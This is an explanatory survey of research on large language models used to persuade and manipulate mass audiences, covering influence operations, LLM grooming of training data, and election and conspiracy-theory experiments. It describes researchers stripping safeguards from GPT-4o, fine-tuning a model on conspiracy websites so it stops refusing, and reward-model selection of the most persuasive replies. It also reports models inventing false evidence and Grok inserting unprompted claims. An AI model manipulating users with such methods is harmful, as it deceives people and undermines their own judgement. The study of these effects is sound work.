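# How people use large language models to persuade and manipulate mass audiences

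## Persuasion, manipulation and the routes by which language models reach a public

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on vast amounts of text to write and converse. A chatbot is a product built on one, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Almost a billion people were using general-purpose AI systems by early 2026, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than a hundred independent experts. Anyone who wants to change many people's minds can use the same technology. A political party can use a chatbot to argue with voters. A propaganda outfit can have a model write its articles, as well as comments from invented people. A company that runs a popular assistant can slant what it tells users.

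Some uses of language models to influence the public are ordinary politics, and others are fraud. Telling them apart requires definitions, which are not fully settled.

### What counts as manipulation

Persuasion is changing what someone believes, wants or does by communicating with them, fairly or unfairly. Manipulation is persuasion that works by deceiving people, hiding its source or purpose, or bypassing their judgement. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) draw a similar boundary. They treat manipulation as a harmful subset of persuasion, and deception (deliberately causing a false belief) as a special case of manipulation. Rational persuasion is open about its goal and offers facts and reasons that the target can examine. They also distinguish harm in the process from harm in the outcome, so an attempt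 to get around someone's reasoning wrongs that person even if it fails.

Philosophers have not found a single test that identifies every case of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) reviews the main candidates. One theory equates manipulation with hidden influence, which fits a secretly slanted chatbot well but leaves out nagging and guilt trips, since their targets usually notice them. Another equates it with trickery, the planting of a faulty belief, emotion or reason, but this also fits nagging poorly. A third counts any non-rational influence, which would include graphic warnings about smoking, and few people would call those manipulation. A fourth treats manipulation as pressure, which covers nagging but not quiet deceit. The "or" in the definition above lets it cover more cases than any one of these tests, but the definition does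 not explain what those cases have in common.

An influence operation is an organised attempt to sway a public while hiding who is behind it. *The Breakout Scale* (Nimmo, 2020) requires only that the effort rely at least partly on covert activity. Neither definition requires the content to be false.

Three cases show how these definitions apply. Suppose first that a candidate's campaign puts a chatbot on its website, under the candidate's name, to argue for a tax plan. The chatbot is one-sided, but this doesn't deceive visitors, because they know whom it represents and what the campaign wants. It would be manipulative if it made up figures or frightened visitors with dangers the campaign knew to be remote. Its content therefore has to be judged separately, even when its source is honestly labelled.

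An accurate article can still manipulate readers if its operator publishes it under the name of a scholar who does not exist, because readers judge a claim partly by who makes it. A similar case came to light in August 2026, when OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) described the "International Burke Institute", a supposed expert community that ChatGPT users in Russia were promoting. Of 36 articles that OpenAI sampled from the institute's website, 34 were copied from elsewhere. One genuine piece on migration governance carried the name of an Australian professor of food science. Pen names are old and often honourable, and a dissident who uses one to hide from the police is not manipulating anyone. I think most readers would agree that a false identity is manipulative when it helps to persuade, as an invented professor does by giving an article authority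 that nobody has earned.

The hardest case is a chatbot secretly told to favour a policy. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built one for an experiment, reported in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. It argued against each participant's own view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject could come up without arousing suspicion. Even if the arguments are sound, this is manipulation by hidden purpose, because users falsely believe they are consulting an assistant with no stake in the matter. If a company did this to the public at large, it would also be an influence operation, even with the company's name on the product, because users would not know that the company was behind the argument.

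### How a model is made, and who can direct it

Developers begin by collecting and filtering text, much of it from the internet. In pre-training, the model learns the patterns of language and a broad range of information from billions or trillions of examples. Developers can shape the resulting model by choosing the training text. Outsiders have less influence, but they can publish material and hope that developers collect it.

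Post-training comes next and shapes how the model behaves towards users. Developers may train the model further on chosen examples or reward the answers that human raters prefer. A developer could use this stage to make a model favour one political party. If the model is open-weight, anyone can download its trained parameters and do the same, and the developer cannot recall the model after releasing it.

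The model then goes into a product. The operator, who runs the product, gives the model a system prompt, standing instructions that apply to every conversation. In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how the AI company Anthropic wants its models to behave, Askell and Carlsmith tell the model to assume that the user may not be able to see these instructions. The system prompt is probably the easiest way to change the product's behaviour, since a paragraph of text can do it without any retraining. Users also give instructions in their messages, as when a propagandist with an ordinary account asks for fifty indignant comments.

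Many chatbots also search the web and answer from the pages they find, so whoever writes those pages has some influence over the answer. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to treat instructions inside a web page as information, not as commands. This helps more against pages written to take over the model than against pages that confidently state falsehoods.

AI companies rank instructions to settle conflicts between them. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a chain of command that puts the company first, then outside developers, then users. OpenAI has also pledged never to use system messages to deliberately compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. The pledge does not cover products that other firms build on its models.

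A model can also manipulate people without anyone intending it. Training that rewards answers users like may also reward flattery or deceit, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites studies in which products tuned to keep users engaged fostered psychological dependence. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) proposes examining the system's incentives, intent, covertness and harm in such cases. When a person directs the manipulation, the intent is easy to place because it is that person's. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) describes how one might attribute intent to a system based on its designer, the product's purpose or the user, but notes that this gets harder once the system acts autonomously.

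Many cases fall between the two, with a person setting the goal and the model picking the means. Akbulut and colleagues studied this with Google's Gemini 3 Pro in conversations about public policy. When they told the model to use manipulative tactics, 30.3% of its replies contained at least one of eight listed tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. When they gave it only a covert goal and told it not to deceive, the share was 8.8%. It makes sense to hold the person who chose the covert goal responsible for the tactics in that second group, even though nobody ordered them.

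### Five routes to an audience

The most direct route is conversation. A chatbot argues for a position with one person at a time, either openly (overt persuasion) or by working it into conversation about other topics (stealth persuasion). Unlike a leaflet, it can answer the objections a particular person raises, but it can only reach people who are willing to talk to it.

On the second route, the audience does not interact with the model. The model writes articles, posts and comments, and people read them as they would read anything else. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that getting content in front of people often costs more than producing it. Cheap text does not by itself remove that cost.

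Crowds of fake accounts deal with this partly by supplying their own audience. Each account belongs to a fake persona, an invented person with a name and a biography, and together they produce synthetic consensus, the false appearance that many independent people agree. The number of voices persuades people more than any argument they make. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, describe an advanced form they call a swarm, in which AI-controlled agents keep lasting identities and memories, coordinate towards shared objectives while varying their tone, adapt to the reactions they get, and need little human supervision. They state that their article is partly a forecast.

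A fourth route is through the chatbot's sources. In LLM grooming, an operator publishes material so that models will absorb it in training or retrieve it in a search, and then repeat it to users who trust the chatbot more than they would trust the original site. The method should work best on topics that have little reliable material yet, known as data voids. Schroeder and colleagues point to "Pravda", a pro-Kremlin network that duplicates articles across hundreds of web domains. The sites are awkward to use and few people visit them, which suggests that the articles are meant for the programs that gather text for models. This is evidence of the operators' intent, but it does not yet show whether the method works.

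Finally, whoever controls a chatbot can instruct it directly, through the system prompt or post-training. They need no fake accounts or distribution budget, because people already use the product. Velez and colleagues illustrate this worry with the chatbot Grok, which in May 2025 began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments.

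Real campaigns mix these routes with older methods. The operators behind the Burke Institute used ChatGPT mainly for social media posts and filled its website with copied articles.

### How researchers measure an effect

To learn whether a chatbot changed people's minds, researchers need to know what those people would have thought without it. They estimate this by randomly assigning some participants to talk to the persuasive chatbot and others to have a control conversation on a neutral subject, such as impressions of autumn in the experiment by Velez and colleagues. With enough participants, the groups differ on average only in the treatment.

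In a hypothetical experiment, 1,000 people rate their agreement with a rent cap from 0 to 100 and average 50. Half then talk to a chatbot that argues for the cap, and half to one that chats about gardening. Afterwards the first group averages 58 and the second 52, so the effect is 6 points. Researchers subtract the gardening group's 2-point rise because it happened without any persuasion, perhaps due to something in the news. They often divide the effect by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers scatter around the average, to compare it with results from studies that used a different scale, such as a seven-point one. If the standard deviation here is 30, the effect is 6/30, or 0.2 standard deviations.

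"Percentage points" can also refer to the share of people who take a position, which causes a good deal of confusion. Velez and colleagues report that a single overt conversation with a chatbot about basic income moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, or 0.49 points on a five-point scale, which is about 12 points on a scale of 0 to 100. When they treated one of their three questions as a ballot proposal, the share of people on the chatbot's side rose by 21 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values that fit the data) of 17 to 25. Both the 12 and the 21 are correct, but headline writers are likely to use the larger figure.

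The choice of control group matters as much as the choice of unit. Akbulut and colleagues gave their control group slanted information cards, so their results show what a chatbot adds to slanted reading material. This is a stricter test than comparison with a chat about an unrelated topic such as autumn. They also asked participants to sign a petition or give up part of a bonus payment, because people may report a new opinion without acting on it.

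In a side experiment, Velez and colleagues had a chatbot describe social media favourably. Attitudes moved by 0.168 standard deviations, and in a follow-up survey three weeks later the difference was 0.101, about three-fifths of the original.

### The Breakout Scale

Investigators who uncover a live influence operation cannot assign people at random to see it, they seldom know what its operators wanted, and many other things move opinion at the same time. Nimmo therefore proposed measuring how far an operation spreads instead of how much it changes opinion. Content cannot change a community that it never reaches, and investigators can trace how it passes from one community to the next. The scale has six categories, which Nimmo illustrated with operations from before chatbots were widely used.

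| Category | How far the operation has spread | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One | One platform, and only the community where it began | A Polish Twitter campaign of 2017 that produced 15,000 tweets in minutes and died within hours |
| Two | New communities on one platform, or several platforms with no spread on any | "Spamouflage Dragon", a pro-Chinese-government network that drew reactions only from its own accounts |
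| Three | Several communities on several platforms | The QAnon conspiracy theory before the press took it up |
| Four | Mainstream media | A false Iranian story about Qatar's World Cup, which Reuters briefly reported |
| Five | Celebrities or leading politicians repeat it | Donald Trump's 2016 claim that Google was hiding bad news about Hillary Clinton, which the Russian outlet Sputnik had promoted |
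| Six | A policy response or other concrete action, or a call for violence | The 2016 leak of hacked Democratic Party emails, after which the party's chair resigned |

An operation can move up the scale and back down, and a high category does not mean a large effect. In May 2016 the Internet Research Agency, a Russian troll farm, organised two opposing rallies in Houston from some 5,500 miles away and invited one side to bring firearms. That put the operation in Category Six. Fewer than a dozen people came to one rally and about 60 to the other, and nobody was hurt.

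The scale's more serious problem for language models is at its low end. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the scale suits operations that seek to go viral but fits others poorly. Its example is a for-hire service that Anthropic exposed in April 2025, whose fake personas aimed to build relationships within communities. The paper's proposed replacement would also cover individual conversations with AI and the information inside the models. Private conversations are the extreme case, because a chatbot that slanted its answers to a million people, one at a time, might never rise above Category One.

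## How far a conversation with a chatbot changes opinions and actions

Most of what researchers know about persuasion by chatbots comes from experiments with a control group. Adults recruited online rate how much they agree with a view, chat for several minutes with a model told to argue one side, and then rate their agreement again.

*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) describes a typical experiment. In July 2024, three days after a gunman wounded Donald Trump at a rally in Pennsylvania, the researchers began recruiting American adults. Half of them had a conversation of at least five rounds with Google's Gemini Pro 1.5, which tried to argue them out of conspiracy theories about the shooting. A quarter received fixed information instead, to show how much the conversation itself adds. The last quarter debated with the model whether cats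 or dogs make better companions.

Researchers use variants of this design to compare models with one another or with people. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) compared 19 models in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, while *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with people. Some experiments have no neutral group and instead compare two bots that argue opposite sides. The difference between their results then combines the effects of both bots, so it is usually larger than the effect of either bot alone.

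### Three elections and a ballot measure

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, ran experiments during real campaigns. Their American participants placed themselves on a scale from 0 (Kamala Harris) to 100 (Donald Trump) and then talked with a bot that favoured one of the two. The researchers told the bot to be positive, respectful and fact-based, to encourage its candidate's supporters to vote, and to discourage the other candidate's supporters from voting. The Canadian and Polish experiments, in 2025, followed the same pattern. The Massachusetts experiment was about a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, and people with strong views talked with either a bot that opposed them or a control bot.

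| Contest | Participants | Comparison | Difference on a 0–100 scale (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| US presidency, 2024 | 2,306 | Pro-Trump bot against pro-Harris bot | 2.9 (2.0 to 3.7) |
| Canadian election, 2025 | 1,530 | Pro-Poilievre bot against pro-Carney bot | 10.0 (7.5 to 12.6) |
| Polish presidency, 2025 | 2,118 | Pro-Nawrocki bot against pro-Trzaskowski bot | 9.9 (6.7 to 13.2) |
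| Psychedelics, people without strong views | 193 | "Yes" bot against "no" bot | 22.7 (17.0 to 28.5) |
| Psychedelics, strong opponents | 99 | "Yes" bot against control | 14.8 (6.0 to 23.7) |
| Psychedelics, strong supporters | 209 | "No" bot against control | 5.6 (2.3 to 8.9) |

Gabriela Czarnek, one of the researchers, told Science in Poland that the pro-Harris bot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on the preference scale when the conversation was about policy, while the pro-Trump bot moved likely Harris voters 2.3 points towards Trump. Someone who goes from 90 to 86 on that scale still prefers Trump by a wide margin. Lin and colleagues also asked people how they would vote if the election were held that day. The pro-Harris bot raised Harris's share by 2.1 percentage points, and the pro-Trump bot raised Trump's by 1.4.

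Science in Poland also reported that the effects were about four times those of video advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. The study's researchers were more cautious in their replies to referees, which Nature published with *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, writing that the effects were "not that much larger" than those of traditional advertisements, particularly in the US.

The effects in Canada and Poland were more than three times as large as in the United States. In Canada, talking with one bot instead of the other changed each candidate's share of the vote by 8 to 10 percentage points. Lin and colleagues suggest that Americans had already heard so much about Trump, and to a lesser extent Harris, that a few more facts made little difference. The large effects on psychedelics, a much less familiar subject, fit that explanation. But the countries also differ in how polarised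 their voters are and how many parties they have, and the experiments weren't designed to separate these possible causes.

After talking with the American bots, supporters of the bot's candidate rated themselves about 2.5 points more likely to vote, even though more than half had started at or near the top of the scale. The bots' attempts to discourage the other candidate's supporters from voting had no detectable effect.

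In Canada and Poland the researchers also tested bots told not to use facts and evidence. The gap between the opposed bots fell from 10.0 to 4.2 points in Canada and from 9.9 to 2.2 in Poland. Lin and colleagues conclude that facts account for much of the persuasion. One referee objected that the instructions also ruled out rationality and critical thinking, and called the prompt "extremely lobotomizing". The drop may therefore reflect the loss of reasoned argument as well as the loss of facts.

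The bots often got facts wrong, and those supporting right-leaning candidates did so more often. Lin and colleagues had a model with web access score the accuracy of each message in the American experiment from 0 to 100. Their regression implies that the pro-Trump bot's first message scored about 35 points below the pro-Harris bot's, and its fourth message about 9 points below. They found the same imbalance when they generated opening messages with 12 different models, and the bots for the right-leaning candidates in Canada and Poland were also less accurate. The scoring model agreed with professional fact-checkers at least as well as the fact-checkers agreed with each other. However, it also lowered scores for one-sidedness, so a low score does not always mean a false claim. For example, it gave 0 to a paragraph praising Harris's openness, partly because the praise was subjective. Accuracy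 had no visible relation to persuasiveness.

More than a month later, 84% of the American participants answered a follow-up survey. Lin and colleagues estimate that about a third of the effect remained, so someone who had moved 10 points during the conversation was still, on average, 3.4 points from where they began. They defend their method with simulations in which it detected lasting effects about twice as often as a plain comparison of the two groups. However, the method relies on a correlation, which gives up some of the protection of random assignment. The plain comparison found that about a quarter of the original gap in candidate preference remained, which was too small to distinguish from zero. On vote choice, the bots still had a detectable effect of about 3 percentage points on Harris's share, but almost no effect on Trump's.

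### Talking people out of conspiracy theories, and into them

In the 2024 paper *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand had GPT-4 argue with conspiracy believers using evidence fitted to their own reasons for believing. Belief fell even among people who seemed entrenched. Other teams have since repeated the experiment. Velez and colleagues report an average reduction of 0.45 standard deviations across nine trials, citing the AI Trials Observatory, a continually updated review by Tappin, Hewitt and Hackenburg. That is somewhat more than the 0.36 Velez and colleagues measured for a single open conversation about basic income.

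*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans on whether a chatbot can raise belief in conspiracy theories as well as lower it. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a model then argued either for it or against it. Almost all of the theories were false. In the first experiment, the researchers used a version of GPT-4o whose safeguards they had removed. Arguing against the theory lowered belief by 12.1 points out of 100, and arguing for it raised belief by 13.6. The difference in size between the two effects was well within chance. The ordinary version, with its safeguards in place, was about as persuasive in both directions and almost never refused.

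Large shifts towards the truth were more common than large shifts away from it, a difference the averages don't show. With the unguarded model, 16% of those who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. It seems easier to persuade many people that a theory may have some truth in it than to make them firm believers.

In the fourth experiment, the researchers used four leading models of the time and explicitly allowed them to invent evidence. The table shows the results of telling each one to argue for the theory.

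| Model | Conversations in which it argued for the theory | Change in belief, in points | Share of its claims that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | +23.2 | 41% |
| Grok 4 | 94% | +20.9 | 82% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | +16.1 | 89% |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | −14.0 | 4% |

GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory despite its instructions, so belief fell. Among the other three models, the one that made the fewest false claims raised belief the most. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but an earlier experiment also suggests that a model can promote a conspiracy theory with few false claims. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, its arguments for a conspiracy theory still raised belief by 4.6 points. The model could pick out suggestive facts and leave out the context that explained them, so a fact-checker checking each claim would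 find little to correct. The instruction still helped, because it cut the effect by about two-thirds and left the model's arguments against conspiracy theories about as persuasive as before. Part of the reduction came from conversations in which the model, limited to accurate arguments, ended up arguing against the theory.

Costello and colleagues also told participants when the model had misled them, then used a second conversation to rebut its false claims. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. This shows that people can recover from such a conversation, but the conditions were nearly ideal, since the correction came within minutes and addressed the specific claims each person had just read. Someone misled by a chatbot at home would probably get no such correction.

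Politics, religion and age did not reliably predict whose opinions would change. People who trusted AI more had larger changes of opinion in both directions, and frequent users had smaller ones.

### How belief moves within a conversation

Ratings taken only before and after a conversation don't show when someone changed their mind. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) therefore asked people for a new rating after every message from GPT-5, which argued against each person's initial leaning on claims such as "Social media are making people stupid".

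The researchers sorted the resulting paths into two groups. The 44 people in the first group hardly changed their beliefs, with an average final change of 0.04 on the study's normalised scale. The 40 people in the second shifted sharply in the first few messages, drifted part of the way back and then settled, with an average final change of 0.44. The average across both groups would be about 0.23, which describes hardly anyone in either. Similarly, an average shift of a few points in a larger trial could come from a minority who move a lot.

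The samples are small, and the sorting method, k-means clustering, divides people into groups whether or not natural groups exist. People may fall along a smooth range from stubborn to persuadable that the method split into two groups. Asking people for a number after every message may also make them think harder about their position than they would in an ordinary chat.

In Lin and colleagues' American experiment, the pro-Trump bot's messages were least accurate at the start of the conversation. If larger samples confirm that beliefs also move most at the start, participants would be changing their minds mostly in response to the least accurate messages. Nobody has yet tested accuracy and belief change together.

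### From opinions to actions

Campaigns usually want people to act, so a changed survey rating is useful to them only if action follows. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could get people to act, using a sample of 14,779 British adults. The figures here come from the April 2026 preprint; the journal PNAS published the study in October. A model spent about seven minutes trying to persuade each participant to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A signature counted only if the person went to a separate website, entered their name and email address, agreed to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition, and clicked to sign. The control group instead talked with a model about a non-political topic.

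In the first experiment, the conversation raised the share of people who signed the petition by 12.8 percentage points. People also gave about 8 pence more of a bonus payment to the organisation. In the second experiment, which tried new persuasion strategies, the conversation raised the share who signed by 19.7 points, although support for the petition rose by only 0.15 standard deviations.

Hackenburg and colleagues then tested whether the versions of the bot that changed opinions most also produced the most signatures, and found no sign that they did. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second. Neither comparison has enough data points to rule out a moderate relationship. With 15 combinations, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.5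 and 0.5, and with eight strategies the range is even wider. The eight strategies also produced similar numbers of signatures, so there was little variation that opinion change could have predicted.

The results for particular strategies are more convincing. Telling the model to supply information about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions, but it raised the signing rate the least of the eight strategies, by 16.2 points. Strategies that focused on the act of signing did better. Helping people plan how they would sign added 21.2 points, and leading them from small commitments to larger ones added 20.6. A bot that could combine all the methods added 23.7.

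One likely reason is that the chatbots change some people's opinions and prompt others to act. Opinions moved mainly among people who did not already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from those who did. Supporters have little to learn from another fact about nuclear weapons, but they may not yet have signed anything. In the American election experiment, the bots similarly changed preferences mostly among opponents and raised the intention to vote among supporters. A ranking of chatbots by how far they shift opinion may therefore be a poor guide to which of them would best turn out a party's own voters.

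Signing a petition takes little effort, and Hackenburg and colleagues say their results may not apply to weightier decisions, such as whether to get vaccinated. They also say it may be hard to get people to talk to such a bot without paying them.

### Whether participants say what researchers want to hear

A demand effect occurs when participants guess what a study is about and give the answers they think the researchers want. These experiments seem prone to it, because participants rate a view, hear a bot argue against it for several minutes, and then answer the same question again. Participants in the election experiments also knew the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). Velez and colleagues found that people rated an openly persuasive bot 1.55 standard deviations higher than a neutral one on how likely it was to be trying to persuade them. Some participants may well move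 their ratings a few points toward the bot's position out of politeness.

The petitions are the best evidence that politeness doesn't fully explain the results. Moving a slider to please a researcher takes almost no effort, but these participants gave a campaign group their name and email address, and some gave it money. They may still have acted partly out of a wish to be helpful, since the request came during a paid study, but they had to complete several steps and were free to stop at any point.

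In Massachusetts, the bots changed people's views on psychedelics a great deal but had no detectable effect on their views on legalising cannabis. This looks more like a response to particular arguments than a general wish to agree with a bot about drugs.

Participants in Velez and colleagues' side experiment on social media had less of a cue, because the researchers did not tell them that the assistant had been instructed to be favourable, but most of the effect remained three weeks later. Courtesy towards the chatbot should have worn off by then, although participants might have remembered their earlier answers and tried to be consistent.

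Costello and colleagues also argue that participants were not simply obliging the researchers, based on what they said they would post online. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and rated how likely they would be to share it. The share who would publish a post supporting the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points after hearing the case against it, but rose by less than 9 points with any of the models after hearing the case for it, even though private belief had moved about as far. Costello and colleagues reason that participants who were obliging the researchers would have done so on both belief and posting.

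That assumes the pressure to please is equal on both questions, and it may not be. Telling a researcher that a theory now seems likelier is less embarrassing than saying one would spread it in public. People who want to look sensible would therefore report more belief and still decline to share, which is the pattern Costello and colleagues found. After the case against the theory, sharing also dropped among people whose belief had not fallen, as one would expect if some of them were protecting their reputation. Costello and colleagues also think reputation may explain the caution about sharing. They cite earlier research that found little sign of demand effects in online experiments, which probably supports their position better than the posts do.

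## What makes a language model persuasive

Who could run a highly persuasive chatbot depends on what makes one persuasive. If it is mainly the model's size, the few companies that can afford the largest models have the advantage. If a paragraph of instructions or some cheap extra training works as well, almost anyone could run one. Even before chatbots, people worried that whoever held the most data about a person would be best at persuading them.

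Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues compared these causes in a study of 19 models, published in Science in December 2025. In three experiments between December 2024 and May 2025, British adults talked with one of the models about one of 707 political positions. The researchers counted 76,977 participants, but some people took part more than once, and the number of individuals was 42,357. The effects below are in points on a 0–100 scale of support, relative to a control group that chatted about subjects such as cats or working from home. Participants could stop after two turns and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. A month after participants talked with GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the original effect remained.

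The researchers randomly assigned the model, its instructions and whether it received information about the participant, so they could measure the effect of each on the same scale. They had GPT-4o pick out every checkable statement, 466,769 in all, then had a version of GPT-4o with web search rate each one for accuracy.

### Model size

Hackenburg and colleagues measured a model's size by the computation used to pre-train it. The smallest model, with half a billion parameters, moved opinion by 1.2 points, while the largest open-weight model, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, moved it by 8.7. To isolate the effect of size, the researchers gave ten open-weight models the same conversational training. Among these, each tenfold increase in pre-training computation moved opinion by a further 1.8 points (95% interval 1.4 to 2.3).

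Models reliably become more persuasive with more computation, but each further step takes ten times as much computation as the last. Across all the models, the gain per step was 1.6 points. If the trend holds, a model with a hundred times the computation of the leading models of early 2025 would add about 3.2 points to the roughly 10.6 those models achieved.

The pattern does not hold among commercial models. Their estimated gain per tenfold increase in computation was 0.3 points, with an interval from −1.2 to 1.9. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinion by 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 (10.5) or Grok-3 (9.1), which outside estimates put at several times its size or more. It also beat its own August 2024 version by 3.5 points, more than the predicted gain from a hundredfold increase in computation. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute this gap to post-training. They assume that the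 two versions are the same size, since OpenAI does not disclose their sizes, but it is hard to think of a better explanation.

### Training a model to persuade

OpenAI has not disclosed what it changed between the two versions, so the researchers tried their own post-training. One method was to train open-weight models further to imitate successful persuasion, using 9,270 conversations in which people had moved further than their background and starting opinion would predict. This added 0.3 points, a difference that could be due to chance.

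The other method worked much better. It uses a reward model, which scores another model's output. Hackenburg and colleagues made theirs by training GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations for which they knew how much the participant's views had changed. They included versions of each conversation cut off at every turn, so that the reward model learned to predict the final outcome from an unfinished conversation. In the live experiments, the persuading model wrote 12 candidate replies at every turn (20 in the third experiment), the reward model scored them all, and the participant saw only the highest-scoring reply.

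Write *h* for the conversation so far, *r*₁ to *r*ₖ for the candidate replies, and *S*(*h*, *r*) for the predicted persuasive effect if reply *r* comes next. The selection rule is then:

*r*\* = argmax *S*(*h*, *r*ᵢ), for *i* = 1, …, *k*

In words, the system sends the candidate with the highest predicted effect. The persuading model itself does not change.

Suppose a bot is arguing for a tax on sugary drinks, and the user objects that it would hit poor families hardest. With *k* = 4, the candidates and their predicted effects might look like this:

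- Repeat that sugar damages health: 4 points
- Sympathise with families on tight budgets: 6 points
- Explain that manufacturers could avoid the tax by cutting sugar, which would leave prices alone: 11 points
- Turn to the cost of treating diabetes: 7 points

The system sends the third reply. A reply chosen at random would have a predicted effect of 7 points on average, so selection gains 4 points. The method depends on having replies that differ in predicted effect. If the four candidates had scored 9, 10, 10 and 11, selection would have gained only 1 point.

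Using a reward model to select among candidate replies helped some language models far more than others. On the two Llama models that Hackenburg and colleagues tested, selection added 2.3 points to an average effect of 7.3. The smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, went from 5.9 points to 9.0. The study reports this as a 51% improvement, its largest gain from post-training, and it made a model that can run on a laptop as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. On commercial models, selection added only 0.6 points to an average of 9.8. The researchers suspect that these models produce more uniform replies, which leaves the reward model less to choose between.

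They conclude that people with little computing power could build highly persuasive systems and avoid the safeguards on commercial models. The result for the small Llama model, which can run on a laptop, is weaker support for this than it seems, because the reward model that chose each of its replies was a version of GPT-4o, a leading commercial model, trained through OpenAI's service. Someone who wanted to do without OpenAI would need an open-weight reward model that predicts about as well, and tens of thousands of conversations with before-and-after ratings. A government or a well-funded firm could obtain both, but the experiment did not test such a system.

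A smaller study found nearly the opposite about the two kinds of training. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) had 835 Americans read texts on ten political questions. They first trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on conspiracy websites, mainly so that it would stop refusing to write persuasive material. Further training on persuasive arguments increased its persuasive effect by 0.30 standard deviations. A last stage of training on pairs of more and less persuasive arguments added almost nothing (0.03).

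The two studies are more compatible than those results suggest. A model that had just been trained on text from conspiracy websites could learn more from imitation than one that already conversed well. Also, training on pairs of arguments changes the model once, in advance, whereas the reward model picks a reply to a particular person's last message. In the smaller study, by Dalmiere and colleagues, GPT-4's texts moved opinion no more than a neutral text did. This is odd, because Hackenburg and colleagues found that a single 200-word message from GPT-4o moved it by about 6 points. Something about the smaller study's set-up may have muted the effects.

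### Instructions and the number of claims

Changing a model's instructions costs nothing. Hackenburg and colleagues randomly gave each bot one of eight sets of instructions. The basic set only told the bot to be as persuasive as it could, and most of the others named a technique from research on how people persuade each other. For example, deep canvassing means asking about the other person's views and listening before arguing, and moral reframing means connecting the position to values the person already holds. One set, the information prompt, told the bot to lead with facts, studies and expert opinions that the person was unlikely to know.

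The table gives results from the third experiment, which used only commercial models.

| Instructions | Persuasion compared with the basic prompt, in points | Checkable claims per conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Information | +2.8 | 21.8 |
| Free choice among all the techniques | +1.9 | 12.4 |
| Debate | +1.2 | 12.8 |
| Basic | 0 | 4.3 |
| Storytelling | −0.8 | 6.9 |
| Social norms (others agree) | −0.9 | 12.0 |
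| Moral reframing | −1.8 | 2.1 |
| Deep canvassing | −3.5 | 2.4 |

Across all three experiments, bots with the information prompt moved opinion by 10.6 points, 27% more than the 8.3 points for bots with the basic prompt. None of the psychological techniques did better than the basic prompt, and two did worse. The techniques may still work for human canvassers, since people may not feel heard when the listener is plainly a machine.

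Hackenburg and colleagues think that what mainly makes a model persuasive is claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation, whether or not they are true. Across the eight prompts, each additional claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. They estimate that claim density accounts for 44% of the variation in persuasion across all the conditions they tested and 75% among the commercial models. The correlation across prompts was 0.77, but its 95% interval runs from 0.09 to 0.99, so the link could be quite weak or almost perfect.

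The number of claims a model makes does not seem to fully explain how persuasive it was in this study. The social norms prompt produced about as many claims as the free-choice prompt, yet it persuaded 2.8 points less. It called for claims about endorsements, trends and local support, and facts about how popular a policy is may persuade people less than the same number of facts about what it does. The reward model raised the Llama models' claims by 1.15 per conversation, which at 0.3 points each would explain about 0.35 points of a 2.3-point gain. It must have been selecting mostly for something else, such as relevance to the person's last objection.

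The researchers also randomly assigned prompts rather than the number of claims, and a prompt that asks for evidence changes the tone and structure of a conversation as well as the number of claims in it.

### The cost in accuracy

The fact-checking model rated 81% of the bots' claims as accurate (above 50 on a scale from 0 to 100), and its scores correlated closely with those of two professional fact-checkers (0.84). But claims were least accurate in many of the most persuasive settings. With the information prompt, 62% of the claims from the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under the other prompts. For GPT-4.5, the share fell from 70% to 56% in the second experiment and from 82% to 72% in the third.

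Other changes had the following effects.

| Change | Persuasion, in points | Share of claims rated accurate, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Newer GPT-4o in place of the older one | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Reward-model selection, Llama models | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Imitation of successful conversations, Llama models | +0.3 (within chance) | +4.9 |
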